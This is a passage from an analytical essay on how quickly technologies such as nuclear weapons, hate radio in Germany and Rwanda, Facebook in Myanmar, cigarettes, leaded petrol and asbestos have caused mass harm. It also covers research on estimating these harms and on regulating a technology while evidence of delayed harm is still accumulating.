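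The treaty did not stop the arms race, because it allowed underground tests. Most nuclear states stopped those too in the 1990s, and North Korea has not tested since 2017. But in late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026).

### Why proliferation is a poor example of slow harm

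Nuclear weapons caused mass harm within ten years of the discovery of fission, which supports the fast view. Both nuclear attacks took place within a month of the first test, when only one state had the bomb. The bomb then spread slowly from state to state, but the number of nuclear states does not measure harm. A forecaster who lists "nuclear proliferation" among the technologies that did harm slowly is combining this slow spread with the bomb's rapid first use.

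Nuclear war cannot yet count as evidence that calamities unfold either quickly or slowly. Statisticians would call it a censored observation, because it has not happened in the period observed so far. The wait since 1945 has lasted 81 years and may never end. Counting nuclear war as a slow calamity would treat an event that has not happened as one that happened gradually. If it did happen, it would be very fast. Mian and Pelopidas cite a simulation of a war between the United States and Russia in which more than 90 million people were killed or injured within a few hours. A long-range missile can travel 10,000 kilometres in about 25 minutes.

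Of the harms nuclear weapons have caused, fallout best fits the idea of slow harm, but it was slow because illness took time to appear after exposure, and that delay did little to protect people.

The other side has one good argument, which is that the slow spread gave governments time to negotiate treaties, set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow, and put locks on their weapons. These measures probably made nuclear war less likely, and they would have been much harder to carry out with twenty-five nuclear states in 1975. But almost all of this work came after the first calamity, the bombing of Hiroshima, which happened before the public knew the weapon existed.

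## Radio propaganda: how fast it worked and how much it caused

The dates of the broadcasts and the killings are clear enough, but researchers disagree about how much of the killing radio caused. A broadcast does no harm until listeners act on it, and they might have acted the same way without it. This makes propaganda harder to judge than the atomic bomb, which everyone agrees killed the people of Hiroshima, even if nobody knows exactly how many died.

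### From wireless to the people's receiver

Guglielmo Marconi and other inventors developed wireless telegraphy in the 1890s, mainly to exchange messages with ships. Regular public broadcasting began around 1920, and Germany's first station opened in October 1923. When Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, he inherited a national radio network that the previous government had already put under state control. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) quotes Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, calling radio "the most important instrument of mass influence that exists anywhere".

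In August 1933 Goebbels's ministry introduced the Volksempfänger, or people's receiver, a basic radio that sold for 76 marks, about half the price of an ordinary one. The number of licensed listeners had more than doubled by 1939.

The Nazis gained control of radio about forty years after its invention and ten years after broadcasting began in Germany. The cheap receiver enlarged their audience, but it came too late for the election of 5 March 1933, the last in which other parties could compete. If radio helped the Nazis in that vote, it did so within five weeks of their gaining control of it, and through sets that people already owned.

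### Nazi votes and antisemitic acts

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used differences in signal strength to measure radio's influence on votes. Comparing listeners with non-listeners would have been less reliable, because people who bought radios tended to be richer and more urban. The signal in a town depends on the transmitter's power, its distance and the terrain in between, so small differences among otherwise similar places are close to accidental. If votes in those places differ along with the signal, the likely reason is what people heard. They also used local radio subscriptions to check how strong a signal had to be before more people listened.

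"Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany" found that radio at first worked against the Nazis. In the last years of the Weimar Republic, the government introduced political news that favoured it, and Nazi support grew more slowly where people could receive the broadcasts. The effect reversed in the campaign of February and March 1933, when the same transmitters carried pro-Nazi broadcasts. Stormtroopers and police were also intimidating the other parties by then, so the election was far from free. But intimidation would explain the reversal only if it were worse where the signal was stronger.

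Radio then helped the party recruit members as it consolidated its rule. Later, antisemitic broadcasts led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities and to write hostile letters to *Der Stürmer*, a Nazi newspaper. This happened mainly in places with a long history of antisemitism. Where antisemitism had historically been low, better reception led to fewer such acts. A national average would obscure both effects, and it would not reliably predict the effect in another country, where listeners might already be more or less sympathetic.

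The German evidence shows that control of an established medium can change political behaviour within weeks. It is weaker evidence about mass killing. It measures votes and denunciations rather than deaths, and the systematic murder of Europe's Jews began in 1941, eight years after the Nazis took over the radio. SS and police units acting under orders did much of the killing. Radio may have contributed indirectly by helping Hitler secure power, but the Nazis had already become the largest party while the broadcasts were against them.

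### RTLM and the Rwandan genocide

Rwanda is a more direct test, because the killing followed soon after a new station went on air and many of the killers were civilians. The country had a Hutu majority and a Tutsi minority of roughly 10%, and Hutu politicians had ruled it since independence from Belgium in 1962. Several outbreaks of violence drove hundreds of thousands of Tutsi abroad. In October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army made up largely of the refugees' children, invaded from Uganda. President Juvénal Habyarimana signed a peace agreement with the RPF in August 1993.

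Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) had started broadcasting a month earlier. Its founders were Hutu hardliners with close links to the government, and it used many of the same staff and much of the same equipment as the state broadcaster, Radio Rwanda. It attracted listeners with popular music, phone-in programmes and gossip, and quickly became the most popular station in the country. About a third of households already owned a radio in 1991, so RTLM did not have to wait for people to buy one.

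Even before the genocide, RTLM's presenters called Tutsi rebels, and sometimes Tutsi in general, *inyenzi*, or cockroaches. On 6 April 1994 somebody shot down the president's plane, and within days extremists had taken over the government. RTLM then called openly for the extermination of the Tutsi and told Hutu that nobody would punish them for taking part. It named people to attack, gave directions for finding some of them, and read out the number plates of cars in which others were trying to escape. Militias, soldiers and civilians killed at least 500,000 Tutsi before the RPF won the war in July.

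The killing began about nine months after RTLM's first broadcast, or 74 years after regular broadcasting began. Most of it took place in the first month.

Jamming the station was also a possible remedy, at least once the killing had begun. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations peacekeepers, asked other countries to do it. The American defence department estimated that it would cost about $4 million. Opponents argued that jamming would violate Rwanda's sovereignty and the right to free speech, and the State Department decided against it.

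### Using hills to measure the effect

Yanagizawa-Drott tried to estimate how much smaller the genocide would have been without RTLM. The station had a 1,000-watt transmitter on Mount Muhe in the north-west and a 100-watt transmitter in the capital, Kigali. Its founders probably chose the sites to reach sympathetic listeners, so villages near a transmitter may have differed from distant ones in ways unrelated to radio. But Rwanda is extremely hilly, and a hill between a transmitter and a village can block the signal. Two neighbouring villages could therefore have very different reception for reasons unrelated to their politics.

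He used engineering software to predict reception for every 90-metre square of the country, and then calculated what share of each village RTLM could reach. For violence he used the records of the *gacaca* courts, local courts that the government set up after the genocide. These had prosecuted about 510,000 people for violent crimes. Leaving out the control variables, his equation is

ln(*h*) = β · *r* + γ

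where *h* is the number of people prosecuted in a village, *r* is the share of the village with RTLM reception, and γ is a separate constant for each commune, the administrative area above the village. The constant means that he compares villages only with others in the same commune. The controls cover each village's altitude, how rugged it is and how far it is from the transmitter, which leaves mainly the accident of which hills stand in between.

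Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that β is about 0.5. Since e^0.5 is about 1.65, a village with full reception had roughly 65% more people prosecuted than one with none. But few villages had close to full reception, and a typical difference in reception between villages raised participation by 12% or 13%.

He also found more militia violence in villages whose neighbours, up to ten kilometres away, had good reception. This would make sense if RTLM persuaded some militia members, who then went to nearby villages to recruit and kill. He found no such spillover for less organised violence. To estimate the total effect, he calculated how many people would still have taken part if no village had received RTLM.

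| Type of violence | People prosecuted | Number due to RTLM | Share due to RTLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militias and other organised groups | 77,000 | 22,000 | 29% |
| Other civilians | 433,000 | 28,000 | 6.5% |
| Total | 510,000 | 51,000 | 9.9% |

The rows do not add up exactly because of rounding. If deaths were proportional to prosecutions, RTLM caused about 50,000 deaths, although Yanagizawa-Drott calls that assumption speculative.

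Villages with good reception might already have been different, or radio might have affected the courts rather than the killing. He checked several village characteristics, such as population density and distance to a main road, and found no link with RTLM reception. Reception of Radio Rwanda, which was much less extreme, had no clear effect on prosecutions. He also used a household survey from around 2000, which did not depend on the courts, and found that more of the respondents' children had died where RTLM reception was better. This pattern held only for households that had lived in the same village during the genocide. These checks make it fairly likely that the broadcasts had some effect.

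The size of the effect is less certain. About 16,000 of the 22,000 militia members in the table come from the spillover estimate, which is imprecise. Its central value is 2.04 on the same scale as β, but the data are consistent with a value as low as 0.53, which would remove most of those 16,000 people from the total. The result for other civilians is also only weakly significant.

As in Germany, the effect of radio propaganda seems to have depended on the audience. RTLM's effect was about half as strong where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was six percentage points higher, perhaps because people who could read had access to more moderate newspapers. It was also weaker where Tutsi were a larger share of the population, possibly because attacking them seemed riskier.

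### Reception, timing and local organisation

In 2007, seven years before Yanagizawa-Drott's study, the political scientist Scott Straus published findings that challenged the popular belief that radio drove the genocide. A condensed version appears in Straus, *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*. He objects to phrases such as "radio machete", which imply that Rwandans heard an order and picked up a weapon.

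One of Straus's objections is that the genocide was nationwide but RTLM didn't reach the whole country. He relied partly on a radio technician who testified at the trial of RTLM's founders that the Mount Muhe transmitter was the weaker of the station's two. The government data that Yanagizawa-Drott used list it as ten times as powerful as the one in Kigali, so Straus may have underestimated the station's range. But his basic point holds even on Yanagizawa-Drott's figures, in which the average village had reception over only about a fifth of its area, and half of all villages had it over 10% or less.

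Straus also compared the places that RTLM might have reached with the dates on which violence began. In some areas it started immediately after the president's death, and in others it took two weeks or more. Giti, a commune under government control, had no genocide. He tried four guesses about RTLM's range, and none matched the dates well. The guess based on the technician's evidence covered mostly areas where the killing began early, but it missed many others where it began just as early. The sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm later found that violence did tend to start sooner in communes with better RTLM coverage.

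Another problem is that the most extreme surviving broadcasts come mainly from mid-May onwards, when most of the victims were already dead. The court that convicted RTLM's founders listed only about ten cases in which attackers went after a person or place the station had just named. Even two hundred such cases would be a tiny fraction of the killing. However, Straus had transcripts of only 34 broadcasts, and just four definitely came from the worst month. With so few transcripts, the lack of extreme ones from April is fairly weak evidence that no extreme broadcasts aired that month.

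His best evidence is a 2002 survey of 210 people in 15 prisons who had confessed and been sentenced for their part in the genocide. Asked whether radio had led them to take part, 85% said no and 15% said yes. Nobody named it as the most important reason. They usually described local officials and violent young men recruiting others from house to house or in bars and markets. Prisoners may lie, but blaming the radio would have been a convenient excuse, so it is telling that few did.

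RTLM could still have played an important role, since survey respondents who said radio had incited them were also more likely to be leaders and to have committed more violence. Straus cannot tell whether the broadcasts made them more violent or whether violent people preferred the station. He concludes that radio had "a marginal but real impact", mostly by encouraging hardliners and showing everyone else who was in charge. Yanagizawa-Drott cites the same interviews to support his own account, that a few listeners recruited many non-listeners. The two researchers disagree less than their reputations suggest. An effect of 10% might reasonably be called marginal, and it is close to the 15% who blamed the radio, though the two percentages measure different things. Straus kept to his conclusion in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), five years after Yanagizawa-Drott's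 paper.

*Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning, 2018) raises a more technical challenge. Gordon Danning, who worked for the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education, an American free-speech organisation, mainly objects that measuring a village's radio reception doesn't measure how much its people listened. Studies in Zambia and Kenya found that people carried radios to the fields and listened together in bars. Rwandans also listened at work and at the market, and most of their farmland was on slopes, where reception is better than in the valleys. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climbed down and told people what he had heard, so a militia could still have been well informed in a village with little reception on the map.

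Danning treats this as a reason to doubt the result, but it could equally mean that Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate is too low. If people in villages with poor reception heard RTLM anyway, comparing villages would understate the station's effect. The estimate would be too high only if the errors in measuring reception were correlated with the violence. Danning suggests that they might be, because the terrain the software uses to predict the signal may also have influenced whether families settled on hillsides or valley floors. That is possible, but he does not show that it happened.

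Danning's evidence on local organisation is similar to Straus's. In the commune of Maraba, killing began nearly two weeks after the president's death but only a day after the new president visited, and within four days most of the local Tutsi were dead. Maraba had poor RTLM reception, as Danning acknowledges, so the case shows that organisers could do without radio where they had to, but not that radio was useless elsewhere. He also cites a later study in which Nyseth Brehm analysed Yanagizawa-Drott's data by commune and found no significant link between RTLM coverage and the level of killing. But the original design had the advantage of comparing near neighbours, which is lost when whole communes are compared.

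Danning then tested whether reception helps to predict violence. He fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to some of the villages, used it to predict the number of prosecutions in the rest, and did the same without the reception variable. Including reception did not improve the predictions. This is strong evidence against radio being the main cause, but much weaker evidence against it having a small effect. With 10% reception, as in the median village, Yanagizawa-Drott's model implies only about 5% more participants than with no reception, and villages differed by far more than that for other reasons.

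Danning himself concludes that the 10% estimate is "not entirely inconsistent" with earlier research. So the critics have a strong case that radio was not the main cause of the genocide, but a much weaker case that it didn't add tens of thousands of participants.

### Facebook in Myanmar

In Myanmar, the internet spread much faster than radio had. Only about 1% of the population had phones in 2010, according to GZERO Media's *Digital Incitement*. Military rule gave way to a nominally civilian government in 2011, and in 2014 two foreign companies began selling SIM cards for about $1.50. Millions of people went online for the first time, mostly through Facebook.

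On 25 August 2017 militants from the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar, attacked police posts in Rakhine State. The army responded by murdering and raping Rohingya villagers and burning their homes. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, surveyed refugees and estimated that at least 6,700 Rohingya died violently in the first month. Silicon Republic's *UN criticises Facebook for its role in spread of hate speech* reports that more than 600,000 fled to Bangladesh. The army's campaign came 13 years after Facebook launched, but only three years after cheap SIM cards arrived in Myanmar.

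In March 2018 Marzuki Darusman, who chaired the United Nations fact-finding mission, said that social media had played a "determining role", Time reported. The mission's full report that August was more cautious. It called the role of social media "significant" and Facebook a "useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate", according to Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018). The report also described decades of official discrimination against the Rohingya and called for senior generals to be prosecuted for genocide.

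Quartz attributes the propaganda to the nationalist monk Ashin Wirathu and to government and army accounts. According to Transcend, the New York Times reported in October 2018 that the army had spent years using Facebook to spread hatred and false news. This makes it hard to date the "capture" of the medium, since Myanmar's army opened accounts on a service that anyone could use, whereas RTLM's founders built their own station. Silicon Republic reported that on the day the UN report appeared, a year after the massacres, Facebook announced it had banned a number of accounts for stoking ethnic and religious tension.

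Nobody has an estimate for Myanmar comparable to the 10% for Rwanda, partly because Facebook holds the records of who saw which posts. The UN mission asked social media companies to allow an independent examination of how people had used their platforms for incitement, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar*.

Even complete records might not be enough, because researchers would still need places that were alike except for their access to Facebook, and phones tend to arrive first in towns and along roads. Studies of phone coverage also give conflicting results. Of those that Danning reviews, several link better coverage to more collective violence in Africa, one links it to fewer attacks in Iraq, and another finds less violent conflict in the parts of Myanmar where more people had phones.

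In Rwanda, a researcher can count the civilians who joined in the killing and ask how many would have stayed at home without RTLM. That method works less well in Rakhine, where the army did most of the killing and its generals could give orders without Facebook. Online hatred may have mattered mainly by persuading the public to accept or welcome the campaign, and a count of attackers would not show that effect. The army had also driven out about 200,000 Rohingya in 1978 and around 250,000 in 1991–92, before the country had social media. Those expulsions were less deadly, but they make it plausible that something terrible would have happened in 2017 even without social media.

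### Attributing a share of a calamity

Shares such as RTLM's 10% need not add up to 100%, because each measures how much of the harm would have been prevented by removing that cause alone. Suppose a militia would have attacked a village only if it had both weapons and a broadcast telling it whom to attack. Removing either would have saved everyone, so weapons and radio each have a share of 100%. If the militia instead received both a broadcast and a visit from an official, and either would have been enough to prompt the attack, removing just one would have saved nobody, so each has a share of zero.

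The share also depends on what would have taken RTLM's place. Yanagizawa-Drott's calculation assumes that everything else would have stayed the same without the station. But the hardliners might have taken over Radio Rwanda or sent more officials to the villages, as they did in Maraba, in which case his figure is too high. It could also be too low, because a comparison between villages cannot detect effects that were the same everywhere. For example, RTLM may have strengthened the extremists' control of the government in Kigali, which would have harmed every village, including those with no reception. The true share might therefore be well above or below 10%.

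The effect of radio as a whole is a separate question from the effect of RTLM. Nobody has a method for estimating how many people would have died in a Rwanda without any radio, because that country would have differed in so many ways.

Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that about 90% of the participation in the Rwandan genocide would have happened without RTLM, so on his estimate the genocide as a whole does not count as a technology-driven calamity. But he also estimates that RTLM caused roughly 50,000 deaths, which is more than the Hamburg raids caused. A forecaster who puts radio propaganda in the reference class has to choose between treating the broadcasts as a minor cause of the genocide and treating them as the main cause of a smaller calamity. The case counts as technology-driven only under the second description.

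The dispute over how much of the violence RTLM caused matters less to the question of speed. If RTLM contributed at all, as even Straus accepts, it did so within about a year of its launch. A mature medium can therefore contribute to mass killing very soon after organised killers gain control of it, because the audience is already listening and the organisers supply the weapons and recruits.

The nine-month interval in Rwanda was short partly because RTLM's founders belonged to the movement that went on to organise the killing. It is therefore not a reliable measure of how long radio takes to produce a genocide, and in Germany the interval was eight years. Rwanda, Germany and Myanmar are also famous because each ended in mass murder, so we cannot tell from them how often extremists take over a radio station or flood a social network without a massacre following.

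## Harms that build up before anyone sees them

The best evidence for slow calamities comes from products that injured people without anyone intending it. Cigarettes, leaded petrol and asbestos each did harm for most of a century, and cigarettes have killed far more people than poison gas, the atomic bombs and RTLM combined. Exposure to all three products kept spreading while the injuries were still invisible, and even clear evidence often failed to stop it. These cases weaken the argument that slow harms are easier to correct because people have more time.

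### Cigarettes

Lung cancer was so rare in 1900 that the medical literature contained only about 140 cases, according to the historian Proctor in *The history of the discovery of the cigarette–lung cancer link*. Rolling machines made cigarettes cheap from the 1880s. According to American Heritage, smoking spread during the First World War, and doctors first noticed the consequences in the 1930s. Lung cancer killed fewer than 3,000 Americans in 1930 and nearly 27,000 in 1955, according to the ABA Journal's *July 12, 1957 Surgeon General links smoking and lung cancer*.

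A disease that appears decades after exposure has many possible causes. The physician Isaac Adler suggested smoking as a cause of lung cancer in 1912, but in the 1920s doctors also suspected dust from newly tarred roads, factory smoke, wartime gas and the influenza pandemic. In 1939 Franz Hermann Müller compared 86 patients in Cologne with a similar number of people without cancer, and found far more smokers among the patients. Five more studies in 1950 found the same link.

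Sick people may remember their habits differently from healthy people, so researchers next followed people who were still well. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill tracked about 40,000 British doctors. Over the first four and a half years, the annual death rate from lung cancer was about 7 per 100,000 among male non-smokers and 166 per 100,000 among the heaviest smokers.

Proctor estimates that smokers suffer about one lung cancer death for every three or four million cigarettes, and one death of any kind for every million, after a delay of about 25 years. Americans smoked about 630 billion cigarettes in 1982, the peak year. At Proctor's rate, that would lead to between 158,000 and 210,000 lung cancer deaths in about 2007. Roughly 160,000 Americans did die of lung cancer that year, but smoking didn't cause all of those cancers, so the rate seems a little high for the United States. This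 is probably partly because many smokers quit in the meantime, which lowers their risk. The toll was therefore not completely fixed once people had started smoking.

By the same rule, the 27,000 lung cancer deaths of 1955 correspond to between 81 and 108 billion cigarettes smoked in about 1930. By 1955 Americans were smoking roughly 400 billion a year, enough for 100,000 to 133,000 lung cancer deaths in about 1980. Anyone who judged the harm from smoking in 1955 by that year's deaths would have underestimated it by a factor of four or five.

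But latency explains only part of the death toll from smoking, because most of the deaths come from smoking that continued after the evidence was strong. If the average delay is 25 years, most deaths after about 1975 came from cigarettes smoked after the studies of 1950. Proctor estimates that smoking killed about 100 million people in the twentieth century and will probably kill several times as many in this one.

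Cigarette companies worked to prolong doubt about whether smoking causes cancer. In 1953 researchers produced tumours on mice by painting the animals with tar from cigarette smoke, and tobacco share prices fell sharply. That December the heads of the largest American manufacturers met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and planned a campaign that called for "more research" into a supposed controversy. Claude Teague, a chemist at one of the companies, had already concluded in a confidential survey that the evidence pointed to tobacco. An industry film released in 1972 cut the share of viewers who agreed that smoking causes lung cancer from 75% to 57%.

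The delay between smoking and disease made such campaigns easier, since anyone could point to smokers who were still healthy. In 1960 only a third of American doctors considered smoking a major cause of lung cancer, and 43% smoked regularly. Addiction also kept people buying cigarettes after they had heard the warnings.

### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol had an early accident of the kind that ought to prompt correction. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and companies began selling the fuel in 1923. In October 1924 five workers making the additive at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning, some after hallucinating. Companies suspended sales for a time, and the government called a conference.

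Many experts at that 1925 meeting warned about the likely health effects. An alcohol additive worked equally well, and experts considered it cleaner, according to *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a collection of case studies from the European Environment Agency. A government committee then examined drivers and garage workers for some months, found no good grounds for a ban and recommended further study. Sales resumed in 1926. For several decades afterwards, almost all the research came from the industry or from scientists it paid.

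People responded to the accident mostly by making the factories safer. The dead workers had breathed large doses over a short time. Their deaths revealed little about what small doses would do to children over several years, and a study lasting months could not detect those effects. At the peak in the mid-1970s, leaded petrol released about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year in both the United States and Europe. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

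The fullest estimate of the American harm comes from McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*. They started with blood tests from 11,616 children under five, which a national health survey had collected between 1976 and 2016. No comparable tests exist for earlier years, so they estimated children's blood lead from the amount of leaded petrol Americans used. For the share of children with less than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, the official level of concern in 2015, their equation is

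share = 0.87 − 7.94 × 10⁻⁶ · g + 1.77 × 10⁻¹¹ · g²

where *g* is the year's use of leaded petrol, apparently in tonnes of lead. At 100,000 tonnes the equation puts about a quarter of children below the level of concern, and at 200,000 tonnes almost none.

McFarland and colleagues repeated this for seven bands of blood lead. For each band, they multiplied the number of people by the typical IQ loss found in earlier studies of children in several countries, then added up the results. Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 per person. The loss averaged 5.9 points for people born between 1966 and 1970, nearly all of whom had had blood lead above the level of concern.

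The estimated total covers lead from every source, including paint and pipes, although petrol was the main one from the 1940s to the late 1980s. The estimate assumes that blood lead rose with petrol use before 1976 in the same way that it fell with it afterwards. Evidence from other countries supports this assumption, but lead left in city soil could make it inaccurate. The total also depends on how well the earlier studies separated the effect of lead from that of poverty. These doubts are more about how large the loss was than whether it occurred.

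Latency aside, the harm from lead was hard to notice because it showed only when researchers compared large groups of children. Nobody can tell that a particular child would have scored three points higher on an IQ test without lead exposure, and the test is not accurate enough to show it, so a parent or family doctor had nothing to report.

When lead was removed from petrol, children's blood lead fell quickly along with the lead in the air, but the change did much less for people who had already grown up. McFarland and colleagues project that Americans will still be missing 709 million IQ points in 2030, with the total falling mainly because the worst-affected generations are dying. Researchers are still finding other effects. Duke University's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* (2024) describes a later study by the same team, which estimated that Generation X (born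 1965 to 1980) suffered the greatest losses in mental health.

### Asbestos

There were clear warnings about asbestos within twenty years of the first large-scale mining, in Canada in 1879. In 1898 the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. A year later a London doctor saw a patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Gee and Greenberg report in *Asbestos* that Britain introduced dust controls in 1931 but had prosecuted only two offenders by 1968, and did not decide on a complete ban until 1998.

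Gee and Greenberg blame part of the delay on what they call the "latency lacuna". Suppose workers breathe dust in 1930 and develop cancer in 1955. By then the factory has better ventilation, so its owner can say that the deaths reflect old conditions and that current workers are safe. Nobody can test that until about 1980, when conditions will have changed again. The London doctor similarly suggested to a government inquiry in 1906 that disease was less likely now that factories took more trouble over dust. The problem is worse with mesothelioma, a cancer that can follow only months of asbestos exposure but takes about 40 years to appear.

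Harms that take years to appear are a serious difficulty for the idea that people make technologies safer as they learn. Each improvement may be real, but it also makes the old evidence easier to dismiss. Survivors add to the false reassurance. When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s, workers pointed to the healthy pensioners at the annual party, but those whose deaths had proved the danger were missing from it.

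A Dutch study estimated that an asbestos ban in 1965, when experts had accepted the link with mesothelioma, would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030. Greenpeace commissioned the study, so the figure may be on the high side. But even on that estimate, a 1965 ban would have come too late for more than a third of the victims.

### Thalidomide and DES

The German company Grünenthal began selling the sedative thalidomide in October 1957. Many doctors gave it to pregnant women for nausea. The drug damages the embryo during a short period early in pregnancy, so the injuries became visible at birth, at most about eight months later. Many of the babies had hands or feet growing almost directly from the body, a condition so rare that most doctors had never seen it.

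In 1961 William McBride in Australia and Widukind Lenz in Germany independently linked the sedative thalidomide to birth defects. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in late November, less than two weeks after Lenz warned the company. By then it had harmed more than 10,000 children, including some not yet born. It had been on sale in Germany for only four years.

Either the short latency or the distinctive injury could explain the quick discovery. Diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone, helps separate the two explanations. Doctors prescribed it to pregnant women from the 1940s, and it too caused an injury that was otherwise very rare, a vaginal cancer in some of their daughters. But the cancer usually appeared in the daughters' teens or twenties, and researchers did not link it to the drug until 1971. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* describes the effect on the next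 generation as a complete surprise. Two drugs are a small sample, but the comparison suggests that a distinctive injury leads to quick discovery only if it also appears quickly.

### Warnings and action

*Twelve late lessons* comes from the first *Late lessons* volume (2001), which examined when a credible warning appeared in each of fourteen cases and when governments acted. The gap was usually years or decades, and sometimes more than a century. In several cases nobody had collected the relevant health data. The editors suspect that officials assumed evidence of harm would emerge by itself, in time for them to act.

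The table gives some gaps for the cases above, along with one that went better.

| Case | Warning | Action | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, Britain | Factory inspector's report, 1898 | Government adopts a ban, 1998 | 100 years |
| Leaded petrol, United States | Experts' warnings, 1925 | Phase-out begins, 1970s | About 50 years |
| Cigarettes, United States | Five studies, 1950 | Consumption starts to fall after 1982 | 32 years |
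| CFCs, worldwide | Theory of ozone damage, 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 years |
| Thalidomide, West Germany | Lenz's warning, November 1961 | Withdrawal, November 1961 | Under two weeks |

CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, are the best example here of a slow harm that people corrected in time. In 1974 chemists proposed that the gases would destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned them in aerosols in 1977, and governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol ten years later, before most of the expected skin cancers could have appeared. Slowness probably did make this case safer, because scientists had a theory that predicted the harm and could measure the ozone directly, so nobody had to wait for people to get sick.

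The *Late lessons* cases are good evidence about why warnings fail, but they cannot show how often they fail. According to the European Environment Agency's *Introduction* to the first volume, the editors chose well-known hazards whose effects were by then well understood, and in every case people had wrongly believed the product or activity harmless. A hazard that regulators caught in time would not have qualified. Many of the contributors had also taken part in the events they described. Greenberg, for example, had helped set up the first register of mesothelioma cases.

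The 2001 editors also looked for false alarms, in which governments had restricted something harmless, but found no convincing examples. For the 2013 volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms and judged only four to be real ones, including the American swine flu scare of 1976 and the restrictions on saccharin. The European Environment Agency concludes that false alarms are rare. That may be right, but many of the other 84 cases were not clear hazards either. In some the science was unsettled, and in others governments had never imposed a restriction.

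These volumes offer some support for expecting small harms first. Asbestos, benzene, radiation and several other hazards caused quick, obvious injuries before the slow ones, sometimes decades before. But CFCs and mad cow disease caused no such early injuries. An early injury could also lead people to fix the wrong problem, as happened with leaded petrol.

### Learning while a technology grows

If some harms take decades to appear, regulators have to decide how far a technology should spread in the meantime. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model this choice mathematically in *Technology Speed Limits*. They assume that a technology is either good or bad for society, and that nobody knows which at the start. Expanding its use increases the benefit if it is good and the harm if it is bad, and the expansion cannot be reversed. A firm decides how fast to expand, but it gives too little weight to the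 harm, because other people bear some of it, or too much weight to the gains, because it keeps an outsized share of the profits.

People in the model learn by doing, which means expanding the technology and watching what happens, at the risk of spreading something dangerous. They also learn by waiting, because some effects take time to appear however widely the technology is used, but this postpones the benefits.

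Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an "adaptive speed limit", under which the regulator uses the evidence so far to set a maximum scale for each date, and the firm may choose any scale up to that maximum. They prove that no other policy guarantees society a better result in the worst case, whatever the firm privately knows and however strongly it favours expansion. A firm that stays below the limit expects to gain by waiting for more information, and society, which has more reason to fear the harm, gains at least as much. The guarantee therefore holds even when a firm knows more than its regulator, as tobacco companies did.

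Long latency removes most of what people can learn by doing. Expanding a product tenfold this year reveals nothing this year about an injury that takes 25 years to appear. A simple calculation shows how much stays hidden. If the number of people using a product doubles every *D* years, and the injury appears *L* years after exposure, the share of the harm already caused that anyone can see is

2^(−L/D)

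because the visible injuries all come from exposure at least *L* years ago, when total exposure was smaller by *L/D* doublings. The table applies this to three latencies.

| Latency | Use doubles every 2 years | Every 10 years | Every 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (thalidomide) | 79% | 95% | 98% |
| 25 years (cigarettes) | 0.02% | 18% | 42% |
| 40 years (mesothelioma) | 0.0001% | 6% | 25% |

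Regulators would have to keep the doubling time at least as long as the latency to see even half the harm. For an injury like lung cancer, that means letting use double no more than once every 25 years. This limit would have saved many lives if governments had applied it to cigarettes, but applying it to antibiotics would have kept them from most patients for decades. The model includes the harm from such delays, so its results don't support slow growth for every technology. The right speed depends on how likely the harm seemed beforehand and how much people would lose by waiting.

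Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that precaution should override every other consideration only when the harm could spread everywhere and be irreversible, because evidence of that kind of harm would come too late to use. They think there was a good precautionary case against cigarettes long before there was proof, but they would have weighed it against other considerations.

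Koh and Sanguanmoo, who have AI firms partly in mind, write that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. That conclusion is reasonable for harms that appear quickly. It is much weaker for slow ones, since the early years of mass smoking also passed without visible injuries.

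Regulators can sometimes avoid the wait by measuring something that changes before people fall ill, such as the ozone layer or the lead in children's blood. Animal tests can also help, because animals develop tumours much sooner than people. The Argentine doctor Angel Roffo produced tumours on rabbits with condensed tobacco smoke in 1931, nineteen years before the five human studies, but the cigarette industry ridiculed his work.

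## What counts of past catastrophes and rules of thumb can say about a new technology

People cite guns, atomic bombs, hate radio and cigarettes in this dispute because they find them instructive, but a forecaster who chose four other cases might reach a different conclusion. One way to avoid choosing cases is to define catastrophe first and then count every event that meets the definition.

### Counting catastrophes

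In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divided each death toll by the world's population when the event began. Eighty-five events killed at least 0.1% of humanity: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labour and 3 natural disasters. Seventeen of them killed at least 1% of humanity in less than ten years. Eleven of those began after 1500, which implies about a 2% chance of one beginning in any given year.

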